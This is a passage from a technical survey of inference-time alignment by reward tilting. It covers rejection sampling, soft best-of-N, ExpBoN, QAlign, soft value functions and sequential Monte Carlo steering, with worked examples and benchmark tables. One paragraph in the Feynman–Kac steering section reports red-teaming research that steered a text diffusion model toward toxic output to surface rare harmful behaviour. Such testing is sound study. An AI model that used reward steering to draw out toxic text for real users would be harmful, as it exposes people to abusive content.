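Rejection sampling produces the tilted distribution exactly. It draws an output x from the base model and accepts it with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the largest possible reward. If it rejects x, it draws again. We have already used this procedure on the three responses, when we accepted about 291 of 1,000 draws. On average a draw passes with probability Z·exp(−r_max/β), so the expected number of draws is

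exp(r_max/β) / Z.

In the example this is 3.4 at β = 1 and 6.6 at β = 0.5. It is also the largest ratio of tilted to base probability for any output, which *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) calls the sequence-level coverage coefficient.

As β shrinks, the expected number of draws approaches one over the base model's probability of producing a top-reward output. That is 10 in the example, but it would be a million if that probability were one in a million. Longer outputs also require more draws. If a text consisted of ten independent parts, each with the three options above, and its reward were the sum of the parts' rewards, then at β = 1 it would take 3.43¹⁰ ≈ 225,000 draws on average to get one accepted text.

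We also need to know r_max. Setting it too high by c multiplies the number of draws by exp(c/β). If we set it too low, every output above the assumed maximum passes with probability one, so the best outputs come up less often than they should.

A simpler variant draws samples until one's reward reaches a threshold, which is the same as conditioning on a hard rule. If a fraction w of base samples pass, this takes 1/w draws on average. Beirami and colleagues show that its divergence is log(1/w) and its win rate is 1 − w/2. With w = 1/4, it takes four draws on average and has a win rate of 87.5% and a divergence of 1.39. Best-of-4 has a win rate of 80% and a divergence of 0.64. Using a threshold gives more reward for the same average number of draws, but Beirami and colleagues find that best-of-N does better at equal divergence.

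### Soft best-of-N

Rejection sampling may run for a very long time. Importance resampling fixes the number of candidates in advance and accepts some error instead. We draw N outputs from the base model and choose among them at random, giving candidate i the probability

exp(rᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/β).

The importance weight of a candidate is its target probability divided by the probability of drawing it, here exp(r/β)/Z. One candidate is then chosen with probability proportional to its weight, and the unknown Z cancels because it is the same for all candidates. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced this procedure for language models as soft best-of-N. It becomes ordinary best-of-N when β is very small and returns a random candidate, which is a sample from the base model, when β is very large.

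For any β in between, the output approaches the tilted distribution as N grows, because, as Jiao and colleagues show in a short proof, the average of exp(r/β) over the candidates approaches Z. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling* also bounds the error for finite N. If q_N is the distribution of the output, then

KL(q* ‖ q_N) ≤ log(1 + V/N),

where V is the variance of exp(r/β) under the base model divided by its squared mean. In the three-response example V is 0.78 at β = 1 and 3.6 at β = 0.5, so with ten candidates the divergence is at most 0.08 and 0.31.

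V also determines the effective sample size, which measures how evenly the weight is spread across the candidates. It is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, or roughly N/(1 + V), so ten candidates are equivalent to about 5.6 equally weighted ones at β = 1 and 2.2 at β = 0.5. When the reward lies between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees a divergence below 0.1 with 14 candidates at β = 0.5, but requires 55,000 at β = 0.1. These figures are for the worst case over all rewards and base models, but they show how quickly the number of candidates needed can grow as the temperature falls.

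### Exponential noise

Soft best-of-N can also make its random choice by adding independent Gumbel noise to each candidate's r/β and returning the candidate with the largest sum. *ExpBoN* (Liu, Wan and Gündüz, 2026) uses exponential noise with mean 1 instead.

This small change links the method to rejection sampling. Exponential noise exceeds a value t with probability exp(−t), so a candidate's sum exceeds r_max/β with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), which is exactly its acceptance probability in rejection sampling. Exponential noise is also memoryless: once a sum has passed r_max/β, the size of the excess doesn't depend on the candidate's reward. If several candidates pass, picking the largest sum therefore picks one of them at random, and the result is an exact sample from the tilted distribution. If none pass, ExpBoN still returns its largest sum, whereas a rejection sampler would have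 to continue drawing. The distribution of its output is

(1 − ρᴺ)·q* + ρᴺ·Q,  with  ρ = 1 − Z·exp(−r_max/β),

where Q is some other distribution. With ten candidates in the three-response example, the inexact part has a weight of 3% at β = 1 and 19% at β = 0.5. Running the method doesn't require knowing r_max.

The error shrinks geometrically with N, while the bound for soft best-of-N shrinks only like 1/N. In another example with three outcomes and ten candidates, Liu and colleagues calculate a divergence of 0.0004 for ExpBoN and 0.006 for soft best-of-N. They also prove that, for any set of candidates, ExpBoN's expected reward is at least as high as that of soft best-of-N. But ρ is close to one when rejection sampling needs many draws. If it needs a million on average, a thousand candidates contain an accepted one only about 0.1% of the time, so the guarantee is weak.

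In their language-model experiments, Liu and colleagues apply the method to single steps of mathematical reasoning instead of whole responses. A small model proposes N versions of the next step, and a large model and a reward model evaluate them. With exponential noise, the program can stop at the first candidate that passes. At N = 16, stopping early cut the estimated computation by 39% with the Qwen2.5-Math models and by 45% with Qwen3. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was nearly the same with exponential and Gumbel noise, at 59.7% and 60.1% for Qwen2.5-Math and 61.8% and 61.0% for Qwen3.

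Soft best-of-N at each step was more accurate when the large model wrote all the candidates, at 62.5% and 65.9%. For Qwen3 this also needed less computation than the exponential version (2,565 against 3,169 trillion operations per problem), though each step took longer. The gain from exponential noise in these tests was therefore speed relative to one particular two-model design.

### A chain of independent candidates

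Markov chain Monte Carlo produces a sequence of outputs, each depending on the one before, whose long-run distribution is the target. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm does this by proposing a new output and deciding at random whether to move to it or stay. If each proposal is a fresh draw from the base model, the probability of moving from an output with reward r to one with reward r′ is

min(1, exp((r′ − r)/β)).

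The chain always accepts a better candidate and sometimes accepts a worse one. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026) prove in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* that, with the same number of candidates, the distribution of the chain's last output is never further from the target than that of importance resampling, measured by KL divergence or several other distances. Their target combines several fine-tuned models, but the proof also covers reward tilting.

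The chain was tested on five kinds of problem small enough to list every response. With nine candidates, it had a lower average divergence than importance resampling in all five, and in three it also did better than importance resampling with 51 candidates.

For a reward-tilted target, this chain and ExpBoN have the same output distribution at every N. For instance, given two candidates whose rewards differ by d, both methods return the worse one with probability ½·exp(−d/β), while soft best-of-N returns it with the higher probability 1/(1 + exp(d/β)). In the three-response example with two candidates and β = 1, both methods return response A 43% of the time, and soft best-of-N returns it 47% of the time. The target is 28%, so two candidates are too few for any of the three methods.

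Even the best selection rule can only choose among candidates that the base model produced. Kurennoy and colleagues study long responses, for which the ratio of target to base probability varies widely. They show that the number of candidates has to be around exp(KL(q* ‖ p)), even if the selection rule uses the exact probabilities under both distributions. A divergence of 10 requires about 22,000 candidates, and 20 requires about 485 million.

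### QAlign

Faria and Smith's method, QAlign, also runs a Metropolis–Hastings chain over complete responses, but it reuses part of the current response in each proposal. Each step works as follows:

1. Choose a position in the current response y uniformly at random.
2. Keep the text before that position and let the base model write a new ending, which gives a response y′.
3. Compute the reward of y′ and move to it with probability min(1, exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β) · |y|/|y′|), where |y| is the number of tokens in y. Otherwise keep y.

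The base model's probabilities do not appear in step 3 because they cancel. The base model wrote the new ending, so the probability of that ending appears in both the target and the proposal. The ratio of lengths remains because a given position is less likely to be chosen in a longer response. QAlign therefore works with any model that can continue a given text, even if the model's interface does not reveal probabilities. As the number of steps grows, its samples converge to the tilted distribution.

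*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses a similar chain to sample texts that must obey a grammar, starting from a text that already does.

If a task has a definite answer, QAlign takes a majority vote over all the responses in its chain. Otherwise, it picks the response whose wording overlaps most with the others. Comparing QAlign with best-of-N therefore partly compares voting with picking a single response. Weighted majority voting is a fairer baseline because it draws independent responses and weights each vote by exp(r/β), which is importance sampling for the same target distribution.

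In their main experiment, Faria and Smith applied these methods to Tülu 3 8B, an open language model, after its training on example responses but before any training on preferences. The reward model came from the same project. They also compared QAlign with majority voting on a version fine-tuned with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on preference data. The table gives each method's accuracy in percent, with 1,024 responses per question. The tests cover competition mathematics (MATH500), school mathematics (GSM8K), misleading questions (TruthfulQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Redux) and following detailed instructions (IFEval).

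| Test | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Weighted majority vote | QAlign | DPO model, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

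QAlign has the best result on every test among the methods that leave the model unchanged. Its average lead over weighted voting is 7.9 points, but this falls to 3.3 without IFEval, where there are no definite answers to vote on and weighted voting does badly. QAlign beats the fine-tuned model on MATH500 and TruthfulQA and is slightly behind it on the other three tests.

Faria and Smith also trained a reward model for school mathematics and used it with Llama 3.1 8B, drawing up to 4,096 responses per problem. On GSM8K, QAlign improved steadily as computation increased, although best-of-N was ahead for a while before it began to decline. On GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in GSM8K problems and adds irrelevant clauses, the reward model was less reliable, and QAlign only matched plain majority voting, which ignores the reward.

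A QAlign step rewrites half of the response on average, so a chain generates about half as many tokens as it would take to generate one independent response per step. But the steps have to run one after another, so a chain of 1,024 steps is slow even on hardware that could generate 1,024 independent responses at once. To speed up sampling for long outputs, *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models at Test Time* (2026) applies Metropolis–Hastings to blocks of text.

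Convergence is also guaranteed only in the long run, and consecutive responses in the chain share their openings. For a response of 200 tokens, only about five steps in a chain of 1,024 propose a new first token. If a good response needs an opening that the base model rarely produces, the chain may take a very long time to find one.

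## How can a reward for finished samples judge an unfinished one?

Methods that choose among finished samples use as much computation on bad outputs as on good ones. Diffusion models and language models build their outputs in steps, so a sampler could save computation by favouring promising partial outputs. It would need a score for each partial output, which the reward doesn't provide. A docking program can't evaluate half a molecule, and a preference model trained on clean images may give a meaningless score for a noisy one.

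Scoring an unfinished sample by the average reward of the outputs that the base model could still produce from it isn't quite right. Suppose the base model first picks start A or start B with equal probability. From A it goes on to an output with reward 2 or an output with reward 0, again with equal probability, and from B it always reaches an output with reward 1. The average reward is 1 from either start, but at β = 1 the tilted distribution gives A a higher probability than B.

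| Output | Base probability p | p·exp(r) | Tilted | Reward applied at last step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reward 2 | 0.25 | 1.85 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| A, reward 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| B, reward 1 | 0.50 | 1.36 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

In the tilted distribution, 61% of outputs begin with A. A sampler that draws the start from the base model and uses the reward only at the second step produces the best output 44% of the time instead of 53%.

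### The soft value function

The number we need is the soft value function,

v(xᵢ) = β·log E[ exp(r(x₀)/β) | xᵢ ],

where xᵢ is a partial output with i steps to go, x₀ is the finished output, and the average is over all the ways the base model could finish xᵢ. For a finished output, v is just the reward. At β = 1 start A has the value log((e² + e⁰)/2) ≈ 1.43 and start B has the value 1. Since exp(1.43) ≈ 4.19 and exp(1) ≈ 2.72, the sampler should choose A with probability 4.19/(4.19 + 2.72) ≈ 0.61, as in the table.

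A is worth more than B because the sampler can still influence what happens after A. The value v(xᵢ) is the maximum, over all ways of continuing from xᵢ, of the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. The proof is the same as for whole outputs. From A, the best way of continuing produces the output with reward 2 with probability 0.88. Its expected reward is 1.76 and its KL penalty is 0.33, which leaves 1.43.

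The soft value is close to the average reward when β is large and close to the best reward still reachable when β is small. For A, it is 1.05 at β = 10, 1.66 at β = 0.5 and 1.93 at β = 0.1. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) derives an approximation for rewards that vary little compared with β, in which the soft value exceeds the average by the variance of the reward divided by 2β. The reward from A has variance 1, so the approximation gives 1.5 at β = 1, close to the true value. At β = 0.1 it gives 6, three times the highest possible reward.

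If the reward is a classifier's log-probability log p(y | x) and β = 1, then exp(v(xᵢ)) is the probability that the partial output will end up with label y. Uehara and colleagues point out that classifier guidance, an older method for steering diffusion models, uses this quantity.

### Why tilting every step is exact

We can average over all endings of xᵢ in two stages, first over the endings of each possible next state xᵢ₋₁ and then over the next states. This gives a recursion,

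exp(v(xᵢ)/β) = Σ p(xᵢ₋₁ | xᵢ)·exp(v(xᵢ₋₁)/β),

where the sum runs over all next states (for continuous states it is an integral). Now tilt each step of the base model by the value of the state it leads to:

p*(xᵢ₋₁ | xᵢ) = p(xᵢ₋₁ | xᵢ)·exp(v(xᵢ₋₁)/β) / exp(v(xᵢ)/β).

By the recursion, these probabilities sum to one. Suppose that generation takes T steps from a fixed start x_T, such as an empty text or a fully masked sequence. The probability of a whole path is the product of its steps. Every intermediate value appears in this product once above the line and once below it, so they all cancel, leaving

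p(path)·exp(r(x₀)/β) / exp(v(x_T)/β).

The denominator is Z because every output is a possible ending from x_T. Summing over all paths that end in the same x₀ turns p(path) into p(x₀), which gives the tilted distribution, p(x₀)·exp(r(x₀)/β)/Z. In the example, the sampler chooses A with probability 0.61 and then the better output with probability 0.88, so it produces that output with probability 0.61 × 0.88 ≈ 0.53.

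An image diffusion model starts from random noise instead of a fixed state, so in principle the first draw needs tilting too. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) proves a continuous-time version of the theorem, assuming that the starting noise is independent of the finished image. Every starting point then has the same value, so the first draw needs no tilting.

Researchers in several fields found this construction separately. In reinforcement learning, v is called a soft value or look-ahead value, and the recursion is a soft Bellman equation. Probabilists call exp(v/β) Doob's h-function, and they call tilting every step by it Doob's h-transform. *DiMOS* (2026), a paper on scientific design, equates the h-function with the soft value, although the h-function is the exponential of the soft value divided by β. Statisticians use the terms "twisting function" and "twisting potential".

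*Diamond Maps* (Holderrieth, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that exp(v/β), where v is the value, is proportional to a noisy state's probability under the tilted distribution divided by its probability under the base distribution. For start A, that ratio is 0.61/0.5 ≈ 1.2. The normalising constant Z(x) of a corrected classifier likewise measured how much more common an input had become.

The theorem holds only for the true value, and *Steepest Guidance* (2026) notes that the transform has no closed form and must be estimated numerically. *D-DOIT* (2026) likewise notes that the guarantee for its masked diffusion method does not cover the shortcut it uses in practice, which is based on the network's predictions for the masked tokens.

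### Scoring the current guess

A diffusion network estimates the clean image at every step, so the option that takes the least computation is to apply the reward to that estimate. This is the posterior-mean approximation, also known as Tweedie's formula. It requires no training and works with any reward that accepts a finished output. Each evaluation takes one run of the network and one of the reward, and many image models also have to decode a compressed representation into pixels. An autoregressive language model predicts only the next token, so it has no estimate of the finished output to score.

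*Diffusion Tree Sampling* (Jain, Sareen and colleagues, 2025) separates the shortcut into two approximations. The shortcut first replaces the soft value with the average reward, then replaces the average reward with the reward of the average output. The first replacement can lower the value but never raise it. In the two-step example, it makes A and B tie, so the best output comes up 44% of the time, as if the sampler had ignored the first step.

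The second replacement can err in either direction. Suppose a noisy image could still become a photograph of a cat on the left or on the right. The estimate that minimises squared error is the average of the two, with a faint cat on each side. A reward for sharp photographs would rate this blurred image too low, while a reward for small file size would probably rate it too high, since blurred images compress well. These errors do harm only when they differ between candidates at a given step, because an error shared by every candidate cancels when the sampler normalises.

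As the noise disappears, fewer clean images remain plausible and the guess sharpens. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) shows several clean images that each of a few noisy photographs could become. These differ noticeably a fifth of the way from noise to image but are nearly identical at two fifths. The shortcut is therefore least reliable early, when the model is settling the overall composition.

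Jain and colleagues checked the guesses of a diffusion model with 100 noise levels, trained on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians. The guesses were fairly accurate at low noise but essentially random near the highest level. At that level, the final sample is still undetermined, so the true values of different states are almost equal and differences between the estimates are mostly error.

The longer version of *Diffusion Tree Sampling* measures the errors in the values themselves on two two-dimensional problems, one with eight clusters and one with a checkerboard pattern. Jain and colleagues computed a reference value for each noisy state by running the base model to the end 1,000 times and averaging the exponentiated rewards. They split each estimator's error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance. Scoring the one-step guess gave high bias and high variance, and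 both generally grew with the noise level. Scoring a single completed sample also did badly. Their own method had lower bias and variance because it pools the results of many completions.

These are toy problems, and for a large image model nobody knows the exact values. *VaLoP* (Kim, 2026) therefore tested how well each estimate of the value helps to raise the reward. It altered single steps of Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, in the direction given by each estimate. With the one-step guess, altering a step raised the reward less than half as much at high noise as at low noise. The same was true of a learned value model.

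Kim also derives the error in the recommended direction. For the one-step guess, this error comes entirely from the reward's nonlinearity over the range of plausible clean images. If the reward were linear, the reward of the average image would equal the average reward, and the second approximation would introduce no error.

### Averaging sampled completions

A more faithful estimate follows the definition. We let the base model finish the partial output K times, average exp(r/β) over the results, and multiply the logarithm of that average by β. Holderrieth and colleagues state that this estimate converges to the true value as K grows. It uses only the reward's values and also works for language models.

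This takes much more computation because each step of generation now includes many complete runs. For a sampler with 100 steps, checking one state per step with ten completions takes nearly 50,000 runs of the network instead of 100. With few completions, the estimate is also too low on average because of the logarithm. For start A, one completion gives 2 or 0, which averages 1. The average rises to 1.22 with two completions and 1.40 with ten, but the true value is 1.43. As with estimates of Z, the error is much larger if the value depends on a rare ending.

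Two groups, Potaptchik and colleagues and Holderrieth and colleagues, have reduced the computation needed to finish a sample by training a second network. Each group's network takes a noisy image and fresh random noise and returns one possible finished image in a single step, with different noise giving a different image. The training doesn't depend on the reward, so the same network can be used with any reward. Holderrieth and colleagues caution that such networks become less accurate the more steps they compress into one.

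*Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) uses a simpler network that returns one fixed ending for each noisy image. This avoids the blur, but the network can't represent several possible endings. From start A, it would predict either 2 or 0, but not both.

### Learning the value in advance

The third option is to run the base model many times, store every partial output along with the final reward, and train a network to predict exp(r/β) from the partial output. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional average, which is exp(v/β). After training, each evaluation needs only one run of the network, but the network has to be retrained for every new reward.

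Small temperatures make this regression difficult. At β = 0.1, a reward of 2 becomes e²⁰, about 485 million, while a reward of 0 becomes 1, so a few samples dominate the fit. *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends predicting the plain reward. The network then learns the average reward, which doesn't distinguish A from B.

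Soft Q-learning uses the recursion instead. It trains the value estimate for each state to match the current estimate for the next state, working backwards from the reward. These targets vary less than final rewards do, but an error in one estimate can spread to the estimates for all earlier states. Li and colleagues found regression on final rewards more stable.

For language models, *Q♯* (2025) learns the whole distribution of the final reward instead of a single number, so we can compute the soft value at any temperature. For example, if A leads to a reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability, its soft value is 1.43 at β = 1 and 1.66 at β = 0.5.

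Li and colleagues compared a learned value, which predicted the plain reward, with the one-step guess. They used both in the same sampler, which draws several candidates at each step and keeps the one with the highest value. The table gives the median reward for some of their tasks, where higher is always better.

| Task | Base model | Learned value | One-step guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images: aesthetic rating | 5.62 | 5.70 | 6.14 |
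| Images: compressibility | −101.4 | −54.3 | −51.1 |
| Molecules: drug-likeness | 0.656 | 0.852 | 0.848 |
| Molecules: docking to the protein parp1 | 7.15 | 12.00 | 11.40 |
| DNA: enhancer activity | 0.12 | 5.07 | 5.35 |
| RNA: ribosomal load | 0.41 | 1.04 | 1.21 |

The guess did better on images, DNA and RNA. The learned value was better or equal on molecules, including all four docking targets. So the guess, though biased, can beat a value network that has learned poorly, as apparently happened with aesthetic ratings. Since the sampler only picks the candidate with the highest estimated value, the comparison tests how well each estimate ranks candidates and gives little evidence of whether either would reproduce the tilted distribution.

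*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* reduces the training needed by joining the first layers of a diffusion network to the later layers of an existing reward model. A short run then trains the combined network to predict the reward of a clean image from a noisy version of it. This took about 10 GPU-hours for 512 × 512-pixel images.

The original HPSv3, a model of human preferences, picked the image that people preferred in 85.5% of pairs. The stitched version did so in 84.5% of pairs when the images were half noise, 80.9% at a noise level of 0.75 and 75.7% at 0.9. Part of this decline is unavoidable, because a very noisy image could have come from many different clean ones.

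The stitched model also learns the average reward instead of the soft value. Kim adds that the model's training images come from a dataset, while the sampler needs the average over what the generator would produce for a particular prompt. The two hardly differ at low noise, where the partial image already determines the result, but can differ greatly at high noise. Kim therefore evaluates the learned value at a less noisy state, a partial step ahead. This worked best when that state had 60% to 80% of the current noise.

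Errors in the estimated values need not end up in the final distribution. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that a sampler can follow approximate values and correct for them with importance weights, as long as it uses the exact reward at the end. Suppose we give A and B the same value of 1, so we choose each half the time. A value of 1 implies that exp(r) averages 2.72, but at the second step the average from A turns out to be 4.19, so every path through A gets a weight of 4.19/2.72 ≈ 1.54. B's value was correct, so paths through B get a weight of 1. After weighting, A has the correct share of 1.54/2.54 ≈ 0.61. Larger errors in the values reduce the effective sample size.

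## How are diffusion models steered without gradients of the reward?

Importance weights can correct for errors in the estimated values, but only among partial outputs that the sampler has generated. Derivative-free methods for diffusion models so generate several candidates, estimate the value of each, and choose which ones to continue. The estimate usually comes from the reward of the network's current guess at the final output. This doesn't require calculating how the reward would change if the output changed slightly.

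Many useful rewards, such as those from docking programs, don't provide gradients. A random forest, like other predictors built from decision trees, divides its inputs into regions and returns a constant value in each, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. DNA, proteins and text are sequences of discrete tokens, so a sampler can't move a token a small distance towards another one. We could train a smooth network to approximate the reward and use its gradient, but the sampler would then also follow the network's errors.

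### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo generates N partial outputs, called particles, side by side. Each particle starts from its own random noise. If v̂(xᵢ) is the estimated soft value of a particle with i steps to go, one step works as follows:

1. Propose: for each particle, draw the next state xᵢ₋₁ from the base model.
2. Weight: give the particle the weight exp((v̂(xᵢ₋₁) − v̂(xᵢ))/β), which is large if the step raised its estimated value.
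3. Resample: draw N particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights. This tends to copy particles with large weights and drop those with small ones.

The exact reward replaces the estimate at the last step. If each particle also starts with a weight of exp(v̂(x_T)/β), the weights along a path multiply to exp(r/β), because every intermediate estimate cancels. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) point out in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* that the particles therefore approach the tilted distribution as N grows, regardless of the intermediate estimates. Poor estimates only increase the number of particles needed.

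In the earlier example, the starts A and B have soft values 1.43 and 1 at β = 1. Of 1,000 particles, about 500 begin at A with weight 4.19 and 500 at B with weight 2.72, and resampling leaves about 607 at A and 393 at B. At the second step, a particle from A gets weight exp(2 − 1.43) ≈ 1.76 if it reaches reward 2 and 0.24 if it reaches reward 0, while every particle from B gets weight 1. After the second resampling, about 535 particles have reached the best output, which matches its 53% share in the tilted distribution.

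Large image models leave room for only a few particles. Suppose there are four, with weights 8, 1, 1 and 0. The effective sample size is

(8 + 1 + 1 + 0)² / (64 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 100/66 ≈ 1.5,

so the four particles are worth about one and a half equally weighted ones. Resampling makes 3.2 copies of the first particle on average, and with probability 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% all four survivors are copies of it.

To lose fewer particles, samplers commonly resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold such as N/2, and multiply each particle's weights together between resamplings. (An appendix by Singhal and colleagues states the reverse rule, probably by mistake.) Another option is to resample at a few fixed steps.

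### Choosing among continuations of one sample

SVDD (soft value-based decoding in diffusion models) is the sampler Li and colleagues used to compare learned values with one-step guesses. It applies soft best-of-N to each sample separately. At every step, it draws M possible next states from the base model given the current state, picks one with probability proportional to exp(v̂/β), and discards the rest. With the true values and a large M, it would reproduce the tilted distribution.

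The method never replaces one sample with another. It also works for a single sample and is easy to spread over several machines, whereas particles in sequential Monte Carlo have to exchange information whenever they resample. However, each sample requires about M times as much computation, and Li and colleagues recommend an M between 5 and 20.

With their default β of zero, however, the sampler always takes the highest-valued candidate, so it searches greedily for high rewards instead of sampling from the tilted distribution. In the example with starts A and B, ten candidates per step would lead to the best output 99.8% of the time instead of 53%, provided the estimate ranks A above B.

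With β at zero, M and the number of steps determine how far the samples can move from the base model. Choosing the best of 20 candidates adds at most 2.05 to the KL divergence at each step, by the formula for best-of-N. Over the 50 steps that Li and colleagues used for images, the total could reach about 102, so the bound hardly restricts the sampler.

The table gives median rewards from tests by Li and colleagues, with M = 20 for images and M = 10 otherwise. SVDD here uses the one-step guess. They chose N so that best-of-N took about as long as SVDD.

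| Task | Base model | Best-of-N | Gradient guidance | Sequential Monte Carlo | SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images: aesthetic rating | 5.62 | 6.11 | 5.61 | 6.02 | 6.14 |
| Images: compressibility | −101.4 | −71.2 | −60.1 | −59.7 | −51.1 |
| Molecules: ease of synthesis | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Molecules: docking to the protein jak2 | 7.05 | 8.85 | 7.30 | 6.80 | 10.30 |
| DNA: enhancer activity | 0.12 | 1.81 | 3.78 | 4.28 | 5.35 |
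| RNA: ribosomal load | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 1.21 |

SVDD has the highest median in every row, but its lead over best-of-N varies greatly. For aesthetic ratings the two are almost equal, while for enhancers SVDD's median is about three times as high. Sequential Monte Carlo did worse than the unsteered model on all four docking targets. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because its weights are ratios of two estimated values, so errors in both affect them. The comparison favours SVDD because it measures only reward, which a greedy search maximises.

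### Feynman–Kac steering

Singhal and colleagues' method, Feynman–Kac steering, generalises sequential Monte Carlo by allowing other weights, which they call potentials. The only requirement is that the potentials along a path multiply to exp(r/β). They propose three kinds, all computed from the estimated rewards at the steps where the sampler resamples:

- The difference potential is exp((current estimate − previous estimate)/β), as in the procedure above.
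- The max potential is exp((highest estimate so far)/β).
- The sum potential is exp((sum of all estimates so far)/β).

Suppose one particle has reward estimates of 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5 at three successive checks, and another has 0.2, 0.8 and 1.6. At the third check with β = 1, the difference potential gives the second particle 2.2 times the weight of the first because its estimate has just improved. The max potential gives it 1.1 times the weight, and the sum potential gives it 0.4 times the weight because its earlier estimates were low.

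The max and sum potentials count the same estimate several times, so the final weight has to divide out all the earlier weights. This keeps the method correct for very large N, but it can't bring back particles that the sampler has already dropped. When the reward has an upper limit, the difference potential may favor a worse particle that is still improving over one that reached the limit early and can't improve further.

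In tests published in January 2025, Singhal and colleagues steered four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of open image generators. They computed the reward by applying ImageReward, a model of human preferences, to the one-step guess. They used four particles, β = 0.1, the max potential and five resampling points in 100 steps, and kept the particle with the highest reward. The table shows results on GenEval, a benchmark that measures how well images match their prompts. The fine-tuned models were trained further on preferences or, for v1.4, on a reward for matching the prompt.

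| Model | Base | Best-of-4 | Steering, 4 particles | Fine-tuned, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD v1.4 | 0.441 | 0.546 | 0.549 | 0.437 |
| SD v1.5 | 0.448 | 0.524 | 0.546 | 0.467 |
| SD v2.1 | 0.510 | 0.617 | 0.629 | – |
| SDXL | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.649 | 0.581 |

Steering gave the best result for every model, but best-of-4 alone achieved 85% of the gain for SDXL and between 77% and 97% for the others. Steering's advantage over fine-tuning also comes largely from having four images to choose from. Steering can also be added to a fine-tuned model, and it raised the preference-tuned SDXL's score from 0.581 to 0.676.

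Resampling takes little time. On one GPU, generating four SDXL images took 42.3 seconds without steering and 43.5 seconds with it. Singhal and colleagues also report that SD v2.1 with steering produces better results than a single image from SDXL, a model three times larger, and does so in 9.1 seconds rather than 11.5. However, the 9.1 seconds required two GPUs, and steering SD v2.1 on one GPU took 17.4 seconds.

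On SD v1.5, steering four particles took 8.1 seconds and scored 0.54 on GenEval, while guiding one image with the gradient of ImageReward took 20 seconds and scored 0.45. Best-of-4 also beat gradient guidance, scoring 0.52 in a little over 7 seconds. Combining gradients with steering gave the highest score, 0.56, but took 55 seconds.

Steering's small lead over best-of-N did not hold up in a later test. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran both methods on SD v1.5 with the same reward. Best-of-N scored higher on GenEval, by 0.599 to 0.553 with four samples and 0.670 to 0.630 with eight, and slightly higher on ImageReward itself. Details such as the choice of potential may explain part of the disagreement. In Singhal and colleagues' own tests of SD v2.1 with four particles, the average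 GenEval result was 0.569 with the sum potential and 0.616 with the max potential, a bigger difference than the one between steering and best-of-4.

Steering has a much clearer advantage when the desired outputs are rare. To test whether steering could uncover unusual but harmful behaviour, Singhal and colleagues steered MDLM, a masked diffusion model for text, towards toxic writing. Only 0.3% of its ordinary samples were toxic. Best-of-8 raised this to only 3.7% because eight samples seldom include a toxic one. Steering with eight particles raised it to 53.4%. Averaging the reward over 16 guesses per check instead of four increased the share to 64.7%. A second classifier, not used for steering, labelled 51.7% of those texts toxic.

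For general text quality, the results were closer. Singhal and colleagues tested three rewards on each of two text models. Steering with four particles beat best-of-4 on the rewarded quality in all six combinations, but lost to best-of-8 in four of them.

### Why the particles end up alike

In sequential Monte Carlo, the final samples may all descend from one early particle. They still differ if the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, but this noise changes only details once the overall composition is fixed. If the sampler adds no noise after the start, copies remain identical.

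The effective sample size does not reveal this problem, because all particles have equal weight after resampling. Four copies of the same particle therefore have an effective sample size of 4. When Li and colleagues generated 60 images for the prompt "cat" with sequential Monte Carlo and a small β, most looked alike. Images from SVDD were much more varied.

A small β reduces diversity partly because the tilted distribution itself becomes narrow. Singhal and colleagues measured diversity as the distance between images in CLIP's internal representation. For SDXL with the difference potential, diversity fell from 0.286 for independent samples to 0.106 at β = 0.1, while the average GenEval score rose from 0.557 to 0.603. At β = 0.5, diversity was 0.211 and the GenEval score was 0.586. The weaker tilt kept about three quarters of the diversity of independent samples and gave about 60% of the GenEval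 improvement seen at β = 0.1.

Resampling can also remove variety that the target contains. One test in *Diffusion Tree Sampling* targeted images of even handwritten digits. A version of sequential Monte Carlo with gradient-based proposals produced too many twos and too few fours, although the reward favoured neither.

### Phasing in the reward

One remedy is to apply the reward weakly at first, while the one-step guesses are still unreliable. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, do this in a method called DAS. It uses a series of intermediate targets, which *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) writes in the form

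pᵢ(xᵢ)·exp(λᵢ·r(x̂₀)/β),

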